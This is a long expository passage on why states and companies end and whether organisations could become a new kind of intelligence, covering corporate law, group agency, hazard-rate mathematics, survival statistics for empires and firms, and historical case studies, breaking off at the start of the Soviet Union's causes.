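# Why Organisations and States Come to an End, and Whether They Can Become New Kinds of Intelligence

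## What collective agents are, how they end, and what would count as a new kind of intelligence

States, churches, universities and companies are organised groups of people that own property, make agreements and pursue aims under their own name, often for longer than a human lifetime. Historians, economists and sociologists study how these groups form, govern themselves and end. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in them more recently, because a large company already pursues goals without being human. Almost all such groups eventually disappear. Law, statistics, philosophy and experimental psychology all bear on whether they must, and whether one that lasted could come to think in ways its members cannot.

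Lawyers long ago removed the most obvious cause of a group's disappearance, the loss of its members. The English jurist Blackstone (1765) explained in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that people who merely agree to study together cannot pass on their rights and property to the next set of students. Incorporation solves this by turning the group into a single artificial person. In law, all past, present and future members are one person, "a person that never dies", as the Thames remains the same river while its water runs out to sea. Lawyers call this perpetual succession. Blackstone applied the idea even to the village parson, who forms a corporation with all his predecessors, so that land given to the parson of seven centuries ago belongs to the present one.

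Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, every corporation still has perpetual succession unless its founding certificate sets a limit. Yet when Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets in *The mortality of companies*, they found that half of a typical starting group was gone within about a decade. These facts are compatible because perpetual succession only prevents the deaths of members from ending a company, which can still end for other reasons.

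### When a group is an agent

It makes sense to ask how long a group lasts, or how well it thinks, only if the group is a single thing rather than a crowd. The philosophers List and Pettit argued in *Group agency* that some groups are agents in their own right, over and above their members. Building on that book, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gave three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. A person who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and walks there meets all three conditions. So does a company whose board adopts a forecast of falling sales, sets a profit target and closes a factory to reach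 it, even if several directors privately doubt the forecast.

A group that meets these conditions is a collective agent, but many groups do not meet them. The pedestrians on a street have no shared goal that would help explain where they go. Striking workers share a goal and coordinate, but List still attributes the agency to the individual strikers, because acting together is not enough to create a further agent. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree. A cabinet, for example, can quarrel for months and still conduct a foreign policy that outsiders can predict.

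Procedure turns many opinions into one decision. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces this idea to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a corporation has an "internal decision structure", consisting of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for combining individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. Blackstone had described much the same thing in legal terms. A majority vote counted as the corporation's act and the common seal made it binding, whereas members who all signed separately bound only themselves. These details could matter for a corporation's survival. Some founders had required unanimity, which hindered Henry VIII when he wanted church corporations to surrender their lands. A statute of his reign voided any private rule that let a minority block a grant by the head and the majority, so they could then give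 up the corporation's lands over the minority's objection.

The obvious objection to collective agency is that only the members ever do anything. Fourie credits the philosopher Manuel Velasquez with the strongest sustained version. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions and, at most, shapes them. In his view, people literally have beliefs and purposes because they have conscious minds. We speak of a company's intentions only "as if" it had any, either by analogy or because a court has declared that it will treat the company that way.

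Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, as agents that choose means to ends, because their behaviour makes little sense otherwise. (A profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested calculator better than any human being does.) List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without supposing that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. We believe in gravity for the same reason. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) later added a point about levels of description. A complete account of someone's neurons would not make it false that she raised her arm because she meant to vote yes. Her intention explains the act better, since she would have raised her arm in many slightly different brain states, but not without the intention. List is writing about AI systems,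 but the argument also applies to groups. It can still be true that a ministry acted, even though each of its acts is also the act of some official.

This does not refute Velasquez on consciousness, but whether a company feels anything has no bearing on how long it lasts or which problems it can solve. Both depend on a set of aims and working beliefs that stays recognisable while the people change, and on this point List's argument is stronger. When a policy continues after all the officials who began it have retired, describing individual intentions does not explain why it continues.

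The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) reached a similar view through AI in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He defines a "corporate entity" as a legal construct, made up of other intelligent agents, that can act as an agent on its own behalf. It can own property, enter into contracts, sue and be prosecuted. The term covers governments, unions and churches as well as firms. Some of a corporate entity's knowledge is in databases and memos, but Kuipers places most of it in the minds and skills of its members, including their sense of how people do things there. Organisations lose this kind of knowledge when staff leave, which matters for how they end.

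Kuipers also allows for degrees. The agency of a tiny corporation is effectively that of its founder, while a large one is distinct even from its most powerful member, as Apple showed in 1985 by firing Steve Jobs. The firing proves that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent, but a few senior managers who wanted a colleague out would have produced the same result on their own, and Kuipers grants that one can tell the story that way. He replies that such a struggle among managers may be how a corporate entity decides, much as competing signals among neurons settle on one response.

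Kuipers's definition relies on legal standing and List's on how the group works, so a group can meet one definition and not the other. A rebel government may have beliefs, goals and an army but no legal recognition, while a shell company has full legal powers but no aims apart from its owner's. List's definition is more useful for questions about survival and intelligence, though most of the records that researchers can count are legal ones.

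### Ways of ending

Kuipers called corporate entities "potentially immortal", but added that they can starve, merge with others or be devoured by them. States and companies end in different ways, and several of these endings are less final than they sound.

Conquest ends a state when an outside power destroys or takes over the state's decision-making bodies. The population may survive and keep its language and even its local courts. Regime replacement comes from within. A revolution or coup changes who makes decisions and by what rules, but the territory, the people and usually most of the civil service remain.

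Corporations can end by law. Blackstone listed four ways a corporation could suffer "civil death": an act of parliament, the death of all its members, the surrender of its charter to the king ("a kind of suicide"), and forfeiture of the charter for neglect or abuse. Lawmakers can add or remove ways for a corporation to end. After the Crown seized the City of London's charter in the 1680s, a statute provided that the City could never again forfeit it for any cause.

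In Delaware today, a corporation usually dissolves through a board resolution and a vote by holders of a majority of the shares. Under the Delaware Code, it continues to exist for at least three years after dissolution so that it can finish lawsuits, pay debts and distribute what remains, but not so that it can carry on its business. During those three years it can revoke the dissolution and resume business.

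Bankruptcy differs from dissolution because a company that cannot pay its debts still exists. In Delaware, a court may appoint receivers to take charge of an insolvent corporation's assets and to sue and defend in its name. Some companies come out of this process and trade for decades, while others go into liquidation, the sale of everything they own.

Merger is the most common ending for companies and the hardest to classify. In the data that Daepp and colleagues used, mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of company deaths between 1950 and 2009, compared with 4.5 per cent for bankruptcy and 3.5 per cent for liquidation. Another 2.8 per cent were companies that went private. The study counted them as dead when they stopped publishing sales reports, but they may have gone on making the same things with the same staff. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), a smaller study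 of 53 firms that had dropped out of Britain's FTSE 100 share index, also counted takeovers as deaths, but acknowledged that some may be more like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

How long an organisation lasted depends on what we count as its end, as an invented case shows. A family founds and incorporates the Marlow Brewery in 1900. In 1940 a larger brewer buys it and keeps it as a subsidiary. In 1965 the parent dissolves the subsidiary for tax reasons, but the same people go on brewing the same beer in the same building. In 2000 the building closes, and another firm buys the name, which it still prints on bottles. The brewery lasted 40 years as an independent firm, 65 as a legal person, and 100 as a group of people working together in one place, and it still exists as a brand. All four answers are correct, and a historian who asks whether a dynasty, a constitution or a country has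 ended faces the same choice. For a collective agent, the most natural end date is when the group stopped forming its own aims and acting on them. No register records that date, but for Marlow it would be 1940 if the new owner took all the decisions, and later if it let the brewery run itself.

### Hazard rate and half-life

Once somebody has fixed what counts as an ending, a little mathematics describes how fast endings come. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that something still in existence comes to an end. Suppose that λ stays the same whatever the age of the organisation. If N organisations remain, the group shrinks by λN a year, or dN/dt = −λN. The share that survives beyond t years is then

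S(t) = exp(−λt).

The half-life is the time by which half of a starting group has ended. Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

If 1,000 companies each face a constant hazard rate of 0.05, roughly a one-in-twenty chance of ending each year, about 607 remain after ten years and about seven after a century. The half-life is 0.693 / 0.05, or just under 14 years. At a constant hazard rate, a 90-year-old company is as likely to survive the next year as a two-year-old one. The seven survivors need not have been better run than the others, because a few companies would last that long by luck alone.

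These figures depend on what counts as a company's end, because the hazards of separate causes add up. Suppose that mergers account for 0.03 of the 0.05. A researcher who counts a merged company as still alive, and still exposed to the other dangers, will use a hazard of 0.02 and report a half-life of about 35 years for the same companies.

The formula also shows what lasting for ever would require. With any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, S(t) approaches zero over time. For some organisations to survive without limit, the hazard must fall with age, quickly enough that its total over all future years is finite. If it began at 0.05 and halved every 14 years, the total would be about 1, and some 36 per cent of the starting group would never end. Perpetual succession in law does not achieve this, because it removes only one source of hazard, the death or departure of members.

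### What would count as a new kind of intelligence

How well a group thinks is a separate question from how long it lasts. The usual vocabulary for it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, including original scientific work, good judgement and dealing with others. He left open what it might consist of, so a network of computers could qualify. He excluded companies and the scientific community, though he granted that they can do things no individual can. Other writers dispute this exclusion.

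In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current thinking system. Adding minds or organising them better can strengthen it. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in kind, according to Pablo and Leo's companion entry, *Quality superintelligence*.

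AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, applied the three forms to companies. Companies come closest to the collective form, since they can design every part of a smartphone if the work can be split into pieces small enough for one person to understand. They lack speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. As for quality, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein succeeded. Nobody has tested this, so the example illustrates what quality means but isn't evidence about what groups can do.

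Three tests make "qualitatively new" definite enough to hold against evidence.

The mildest test is whether the group does something that no member could do alone. Designing a smartphone passes easily. Taking a national census also passes, although the group adds only working hours, since one clerk could do it given several thousand years. On a stricter reading, the group must do better than its best member could with unlimited time.

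A harder test is whether the group solves problems that cannot be divided into separate tasks for its members. Any group's solution can be divided in hindsight, because it consists of things the members did, so the test must be whether the work could have been divided beforehand. That would require that someone could list the tasks before knowing the answer, and that each member could finish a task without understanding the rest. General relativity presumably could not have been divided this way. A group that reached such an answer when none of its members could have would have something like quality in Bostrom's sense, not only numbers.

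The remaining test is whether the group improves its own way of thinking. In the philosophy of AI, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, as summarised by Fourie, similarly required an agent to be adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it passes from one state to another. Read literally, this criterion is easy for an organisation to meet. Blackstone held that the power to make by-laws comes with incorporation, and any company that amends its by-laws has changed its own rules. To pass the test here, the amendment must also make the company measurably better at finding out what is true or at choosing what to do. The most demanding version of the test is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next one easier to find. A firm would have begun to do this if it learned to catch its own errors sooner and used that skill to find a still better way of catching them.

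## Statistics on how long states and companies last

An organisation that kept improving its own methods would have to last long enough for the improvements to add up. How long it can expect to last depends on its hazard rate and whether that rate changes with age. If the rate rises, as it does for adult humans, an old organisation is probably near its end. If the rate is constant, age makes no difference. If it falls, the oldest organisations are the safest. Researchers have reported all three patterns.

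### Do states age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023), the largest study of how long states last, found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, which allows a few states to persist for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University's press release on the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

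Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, explained the method in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team took the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from Kemp's Mortality of States (MOROS) database, and compared their distribution with the one that a constant risk of ending would produce. They then repeated the analysis on 291 political units from Seshat, a large historical databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both datasets, the risk rose for two centuries and then flattened. The pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession. Because many dates are disputed, the team also used both early and late estimates for when each state began and ended.

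The agreement between the databases is weaker support than it seems. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists Seshat among its main sources, so the two share some entries and any errors in them.

The study concludes that new states have "some benefit of youth in terms of survival chances", which fades over roughly 200 years. The risk then levels off, so a state aged 210 faces about the same risk of ending as one aged 600. Many states end well before 200 years. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion, but its title wrongly presents the 200-year mark as a typical lifespan.

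### Why other studies find no ageing

Samuel Arbesman reached a different answer in 2011 with 41 ancient empires, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for the period from 3000 BC to AD 600. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the full list. The average empire lasted 220 years, and the lifespans roughly followed the exponential curve that a constant hazard produces. (With a constant hazard the average lifespan is 1/λ, so 220 years corresponds to a risk of about 0.45 per cent a year.)

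*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 168 empires, taken from a database that economists had built to study trade. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, close to the median of 207 for an exponential distribution with the same average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical survival curves, gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that a gap at least this large would be common even if the hazard were constant.

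Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Suppose the hazard started at 0.002 a year, rose steadily to 0.006 at age 200 and stayed there. The average lifespan would be about 220 years, and 74 per cent of states would survive to age 100. With a constant hazard and the same average lifespan, 64 per cent would. Ageing causes that gap of ten percentage points, but with Arbesman's sample of 41 empires, the standard test rejects a constant hazard at the usual threshold only if the gap is at least about 21 points, so his sample was too small to rule out the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues later found.

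His list contains weak evidence of a benefit of youth, but one that fades much sooner than 200 years. Only two of the 41 empires lasted 50 years or less, whereas a constant hazard would have ended about eight. Another 16 ended in their next 50 years, twice as many as expected, and after that the rate stayed fairly steady. Averaged over the first century, the rate therefore looks like a constant hazard. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the durations are rounded.

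Sample size does not explain Ciliberti's result so easily. With 168 empires, a gap of only about ten points would be significant, and a p-value of 0.71 implies that the actual gap was around five. The test was somewhat lenient, because Ciliberti estimated the theoretical curve's average from the same data. Ciliberti also notes that a high p-value shows only a lack of evidence against a constant hazard. Still, strong ageing like that in the example above would probably have left a larger gap, so the rest of the disagreement must come from what each database contains.

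One difference between the datasets is where one state ends and the next begins. Arbesman's list treats Rome and Byzantium as separate empires, lasting 400 and 350 years. Ciliberti's database combines them into one empire lasting more than a thousand years, but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. MOROS also counts a change of Chinese dynasty as an ending, and can count Rome's change from republic to empire as one. These choices affect the shape of the curve as well as the average. Suppose a state lasted 1,000 years under five dynasties of 200 years each. Counting it as one state lowers the measured hazard at every age before 1,000, while counting each dynasty adds five endings at age 200 and sharply raises the hazard at that age. China's dynasties may have had this effect, since none in the past two millennia lasted much more than 300 years. But the rise in Scheffer's data remained when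 dynasties were removed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

It is also hard to date a state's end. Kemp points out that the Byzantine Empire might have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans; in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided the empire's lands; or in the seventh century, when it lost much of its territory to the caliphates. If it began in 395, the date in Arbesman's list, it lasted 1,058 years, 809 years or no more than about 300 years. MOROS uses the dates most experts accept, but the experts rarely define an ending. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. It advises researchers to run their analyses on every version.

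The databases also use different criteria for including states, and this may be the most important difference. MOROS includes only states that ruled more than one city and had institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. A realm that fell apart when its conqueror died would probably have lacked such institutions. Leaving out such realms removes many early endings, which alone would make young states look safe. Ciliberti's database includes empires that lasted only a few years, among them the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's Palmyra. Kemp also excluded Elam and the Venetian empire, two of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. MOROS is therefore missing some of the very short and very long lives that give an exponential curve its shape.

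None of these studies found that the risk of ending keeps rising with age, the way the risk of death does in people. That result held across three samples and several ways of counting. The rise in risk over the first two centuries is less certain, because it depends on how completely historians have recorded short-lived states.

The curve is different again when the unit is a political order, which can change while the country itself carries on. *Cliophysics*, a 2010 study of modern African countries, measured how long each order lasted before it changed. In some countries the rate of change followed a U-shaped curve, highest for new and old orders and lower in between, which is closer to the pattern of human mortality. More than 70 per cent of those countries had serious to extreme scores on an index of state fragility.

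Territory is another way to look for ageing. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the land area of 14 empires. If x is an empire's area relative to its maximum and t is the number of years since its peak, then

dx/dt = r x (1 − exp(αt)).

Before the peak, t is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire grows. After the peak, the bracket turns negative and the empire shrinks at an increasing percentage rate. Roman and colleagues attribute the turn to administrative costs that grow exponentially. The curve follows all 14 empires closely, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France, but it has three adjustable shape parameters. Every empire in the sample had risen and fallen, so the sample can't show how often empires decline, or at what age.

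A bigger problem is that Roman and colleagues smoothed out abrupt drops in the record because they thought these probably reflected reporting conventions. They smoothed out Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil did become independent in 1822. Ciliberti, who measured an empire's size by counting the modern countries inside it, found that sudden endings were normal. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until they fell. Only longer-lived empires shrank first, over roughly the last fifth of their existence.

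### Listed companies

Companies have much shorter lives than states, and researchers have far more of them to count. Daepp and colleagues studied 26,561 companies that reported sales in North America between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at any age, and that companies had a half-life of about a decade in every sector of the economy.

A company's "birth" in this study was the year it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of listed companies. A family firm founded in 1850 that listed its shares in 1990 would count as born in 1990. The half-life therefore measures how long companies stay listed, and is a poor guide to how long they exist.

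The half-life also depends on how the calculation treats companies that were still trading when the data ended. Suppose one firm ends after four years and another after six, while a third is still going after 30. The best estimate of a constant hazard is the number of endings divided by the total years the firms lived. That is two endings in ten years, or 0.2, if the third firm is left out, and two in 40 years, or 0.05, if it is included. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that had both entered and left during the period, they got a hazard of 0.099 and a half-life of seven years, which is too low because it leaves out the companies that lasted longest. When they included the survivors, the hazard fell to 0.058 and the half-life rose to almost 12 years. Two methods that do not assume a constant hazard gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

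For half-lives this hardly matters, since seven and 12 years are both "about a decade". Over a century it matters a great deal. Daepp and colleagues used a hazard of roughly 0.1 to estimate how many companies reach 100:

exp(−0.1 × 100) ≈ 0.000045, or 4.5 in 100,000.

Their own better estimate gives

exp(−0.058 × 100) ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

If the world has 100 million companies, the lower hazard rate leaves about 300,000 alive after a century, 67 times the 4,500 left by the higher rate. After two centuries, the lower rate leaves about 900 and the higher rate leaves none. Neither rate could plausibly produce a company like Japan's Kongo Gumi, which reportedly operated for more than 1,400 years. Sixty years of data do not justify conclusions about survival over centuries, because the effect of a small error in the hazard rate grows exponentially with time.

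Mergers were by far the most common exit, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8 per cent, or about 0.005 of the annual exit rate of 0.058. A company that could end only through bankruptcy or liquidation would have a half-life of about 150 years. That is probably too long, because some mergers rescue firms that were about to fail, and because the database lists 28 per cent of exits as "other" and another 15.2 per cent only as "unlisted". The records do not show how many exits in those two categories were failures, but if all of them were, the half-life would be about 23 years.

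Two features of the data suggest that the hazard is not strictly constant. Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years on the market than the exponential curve predicts, perhaps because newly listed companies had just raised money by selling shares. The curve that best fitted the data also levelled off with about 7.5 per cent of companies still alive, which Daepp and colleagues took as a sign that more companies may have extremely long lives than a constant hazard predicts. Compustat records almost no exits before 1975, apparently because many early failures are missing from it, but leaving out those years changed the half-lives by less than two years.

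### Start-ups and mature firms

Companies that reach the stock market have already survived their most dangerous years. *On the Mortality of Companies*, by Richmond and Roehner, gives survival figures for American start-ups from 1947 to 1954 and for yearly cohorts of more than 500,000 companies each from 1994 onwards. In the older data, the share of firms still alive after t years was close to 0.60 × t^(−0.48). This implies a hazard of 0.48/t, which falls from 0.48 a year at age one to 0.048 at age ten. In the newer data, the hazard fell more slowly and seemed to reach its lowest point after 20 to 30 years. The newer figures come from a LinkedIn post, and the older ones stop after ten years, so the existence of a low point is better established than the age at which it occurs.

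Richmond and Roehner also argued that the hazard rises again in maturity, much as it does in people. Their evidence is the 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100 when it began in 1984 and had left it by 2021. This sample can't support the claim because it contains only companies that the study counts as having ended. Whatever the true hazard, the measured one must climb steeply as the last few companies in the sample end. A fair test would include companies of the same age that were still trading. The projected maximum lifespan of 283 years has the same flaw.

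The fall in the hazard during the early years is much better supported. It is compatible with the flat hazard that Daepp and colleagues found, because they measure a company's age from when it lists its shares, and many weaker firms founded at the same time have disappeared by then.

### How unequal robustness distorts the curve

A falling hazard does not prove that organisations get safer with age, because some may have been safer from the start. Suppose that 1,000 firms are founded in the same year. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 0.2 a year, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.02. No firm's hazard ever changes.

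| Age in years | Fragile firms left | Robust firms left | Average hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 184 | 452 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 68 | 409 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 9 | 335 | 0.025 |

The average hazard falls by more than three-quarters in 20 years, from 0.11 to about 0.025, because nearly all the fragile firms have gone, leaving mostly robust ones. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the firms had learned from experience.

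The general rule is short. If each organisation's own hazard is constant, the average among the survivors falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards:

d(average hazard)/dt = −variance.

If organisations also age, so that their own hazards rise, the average hazard among survivors changes at a rate equal to the average rise in their individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. The variance term reflects sorting, because the organisations most at risk tend to end first. Sorting can only lower the measured hazard. It can make unchanging organisations appear to improve, and it can hide ageing if the two effects cancel.

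The falling hazard of start-ups may reflect learning, the early loss of weak firms, or both. The hazard of listed companies may stay flat because individual firms grow more vulnerable with age while the weakest keep dropping out. Daepp and colleagues found direct evidence that listed companies differ in robustness, since those that were larger when they joined the market tended to last longer.

Sorting can't explain a rising hazard among states, because it lowers the measured hazard as fragile states drop out. If the rise in the first two centuries is real, the typical state probably ages faster than the curve suggests. The hazard may then level off because old states have stopped ageing, or because the most fragile of them drop out while the rest go on ageing. Telling these explanations apart requires information that a survival curve doesn't contain, such as the states' size, their wealth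 or how they chose their rulers.

### Have company lifespans collapsed?

The time a company spends in a stock index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies, is different from its lifespan. A company joins when it has grown large enough, often decades after its founding, and leaves when another company buys it, when it goes private or when its rivals outgrow it. Business writers often claim that the lifespan of large companies has collapsed to under 20 years, but that figure usually comes from time spent in an index.

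The average time a company spends in an index mostly reflects how often the index replaces its members. If an index of 500 companies replaces 25 a year, the average stay in the long run will be 500/25, or 20 years. If it replaced 50 a year, the average would fall to 10 years, even if every company that left stayed in business.

The 53 British companies show how much a company's age can differ from its time in an index. The FTSE 100 began in 1984, so none of them could have spent more than 37 years in it by 2021. According to *On the Mortality of Companies*, they had existed for between 13 and 259 years, the oldest being a brewery.

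"Under 20 years" is roughly right for time on the stock market, since a hazard of 0.058 a year implies an average stay of 1/0.058, or about 17 years. But this average covers the whole period from 1950 to 2009, so it doesn't show that lifespans collapsed. To show that, researchers would have to follow companies founded in different decades from founding to closure, using the same definition of an ending throughout. The start-up data come closest to this comparison, and in them survival fell more steeply in 1947–54 than for companies founded since 1994. Richmond and Roehner nevertheless concluded that early mortality has risen over time, which is hard to reconcile with their own survival curves.

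## Case histories of states, empires and companies that ended

A survival curve shows when organisations end but not how. Five of the six organisations below ended in different ways, and the sixth, Kodak, nearly ended. The records are full enough to separate the immediate cause in each case from the weaknesses that had built up beforehand, although historians still argue over which weaknesses mattered most.

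### The Aztec Empire

The Aztec Empire was an alliance formed in 1428 by three cities in the Valley of Mexico: Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan. By 1519 Tenochtitlan, the city of the Mexica people, dominated the other two, and the alliance took tribute from several hundred smaller city-states. It usually left local rulers in office as long as they paid. This made the empire cheap to run, but its subjects had little reason to defend it and still had the governments and soldiers they would need to break away. The empire also surrounded the confederation of Tlaxcala, an enemy it had never conquered.

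When the Spaniard Hernán Cortés marched inland in 1519 with a few hundred men, the Tlaxcalans fought him first and then joined him. The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan that November as guests and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The following summer the Mexica drove them out with heavy losses. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, and without that refuge the expedition would probably have failed. Smallpox then killed Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for about 80 days. It killed people on both sides, including Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan ruler and one of the main supporters of the Spanish alliance.

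The final siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. Cortés had between 900 and 1,300 Spanish infantry, 86 cavalry and between 50,000 and 200,000 local allies. Even on the lowest estimate, the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by more than thirty to one. They included a faction from Tetzcoco, which, like Tenochtitlan, was a founding member of the Aztec Triple Alliance.

Older accounts credited the victory to Cortés's daring. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gave more weight to disease, steel weapons and divisions among the native peoples. The size of the allied army supports Restall. But Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without taking Tenochtitlan, so the divisions alone were not enough.

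The Spanish conquest destroyed the Aztec empire's central government, and the attackers killed or captured at least 40,000 civilians. Most of the city-states the empire had ruled survived. The Spaniards governed through local nobles, collected tribute much as the empire had, and built Mexico City on the ruins of Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala kept its own native government under the Spanish crown, and in 1535 the emperor Charles V granted it the title of city.

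### The eastern Roman state

The Roman state based in Constantinople survived losses in the seventh century that would have ended most states. A war with Persia from 602 to 628 exhausted both empires, and within a decade Arab armies were conquering the provinces the Romans had just won back. The Romans lost Syria after the battle of the Yarmuk in 636, Egypt by 642 and Carthage in 698. By most estimates, the state lost well over half its land and an even larger share of its tax revenue, because Egypt had been its richest province.

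The emperors could no longer pay or supply their armies as before. They pulled the surviving field armies back into Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and quartered each in its own district, later known as a theme. Over several generations the soldiers came to rely more on local land and supplies and less on cash from the capital, and their commanders took over much of the civil government. Commanders learned to avoid large battles, shelter the population in fortresses and attack raiders on their way home. The state held off an Arab siege of Constantinople in 717–718, and by 1025 it was again the strongest power in the eastern Mediterranean.

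Historians disagree about how far anyone planned this. George Ostrogorsky, whose history of Byzantium was the standard account in the mid-twentieth century, credited the emperor Heraclius with a deliberate reform that gave soldiers land in return for service. More recent historians, including John Haldon in *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), describe gradual improvisation, mostly after Heraclius died in 641. If Haldon is right, the case is a strong example of renewal but a weaker one of self-transformation, in which an organisation deliberately changes its own core aims, structure or methods.

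The state recovered less well from its next disaster, the Crusaders' capture of Constantinople in 1204. A Greek government in exile won the city back in 1261 but never regained the old tax base. Rival claimants to the throne fought civil wars in the 1320s and 1340s, and one of them brought Ottoman troops into Europe as allies. In 1354 the Ottomans seized Gallipoli and stayed. By 1453 the state held little more than the capital, a few towns and islands, and part of southern Greece. About 7,000 defenders held the walls for 53 days against an Ottoman army perhaps ten times as large, which broke in on 29 May.

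The conqueror, Mehmed II, added "Caesar of Rome" to his titles and installed a new patriarch within months. The Orthodox Church therefore kept its hierarchy and its courts for family matters, and became the main institution through which Greek-speaking Christians governed their own affairs. They went on calling themselves Romans for centuries. Scholars who moved to Italy took Greek manuscripts with them.

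The Byzantine Empire lost most of its revenue in the seventh-century crisis but kept Anatolia, a defensible region that could feed an army. By the fourteenth century it had lost Anatolia too, and reorganising could not make up for that.

### The English East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 to trade with Asia. Its army won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Within decades the company, still owned by shareholders in London, ruled much of India.

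The Company's main weakness was that it depended on the British state for its powers. Parliament had to renew its charter, and the Company repeatedly needed help. In 1772 it ran out of cash, and the government lent it £1.4 million. Parliament then began to regulate the Company's rule in India in 1773, and in 1784 put its political decisions under a Board of Control of up to six ministers and privy counsellors. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833, leaving the Company to govern India on the Crown's behalf. When the charter came up for renewal in 1853, Parliament extended the Company's rule without a fixed term, so it could end that rule at any time.

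Parliament ended the East India Company's rule in India after the rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's own Indian soldiers. The Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories, armies and powers to the Crown from 1 November. The rebellion determined the timing, but the Company had so little independence left by then that it would probably have lost its role anyway.

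The East India Company continued to exist for another 16 years to pay its shareholders. In 1833 Parliament had promised them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid out of Indian taxes, and an eventual buyout at twice the face value of their stock. An act of 1873 arranged the buyout, and the Company dissolved on 1 June 1874.

The people who ran India hardly changed in 1858. The governor-general, Lord Canning, stayed on as the first viceroy. The Company's civil servants moved to the Crown's service, and its directors chose seven of the 15 members of the council that advised the new minister for India. The Company remained a legal person until 1874, but it had been losing its independence as a collective agent since 1784.

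### The Soviet Union

Four republics founded the Soviet Union in December 1922, and by the end it had fifteen. Each had its own government, legislature and borders, and the constitution gave each the right to leave. This mattered little while the Communist Party chose every republic's leaders and could remove them.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, inherited an economy that had been slowing for more than a decade. He gave factory managers more freedom, allowed contested elections and in 1990 gave up the Communist Party's legal monopoly on power. Politicians in the republics now depended more on local voters than on Moscow, and they began to use powers they had previously held only formally. Estonia's legislature declared its laws supreme in November 1988, Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and Russia, the largest republic, declared its own sovereignty that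 June. Republics began to withhold taxes they owed the central government.

In March 1991 more than three-quarters of voters backed a reformed Soviet Union in the nine republics that took part in a referendum. The other six refused to hold it. Gorbachev negotiated a new treaty that would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics, with the first signings due on 20 August. The day before, senior officials tried to seize power to stop the signing. Their coup collapsed within three days and destroyed most of the central government's remaining authority. On 1 December more than 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met and declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Eight more republics joined their agreement on 21 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

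The causes are more disputed than in any other case here:

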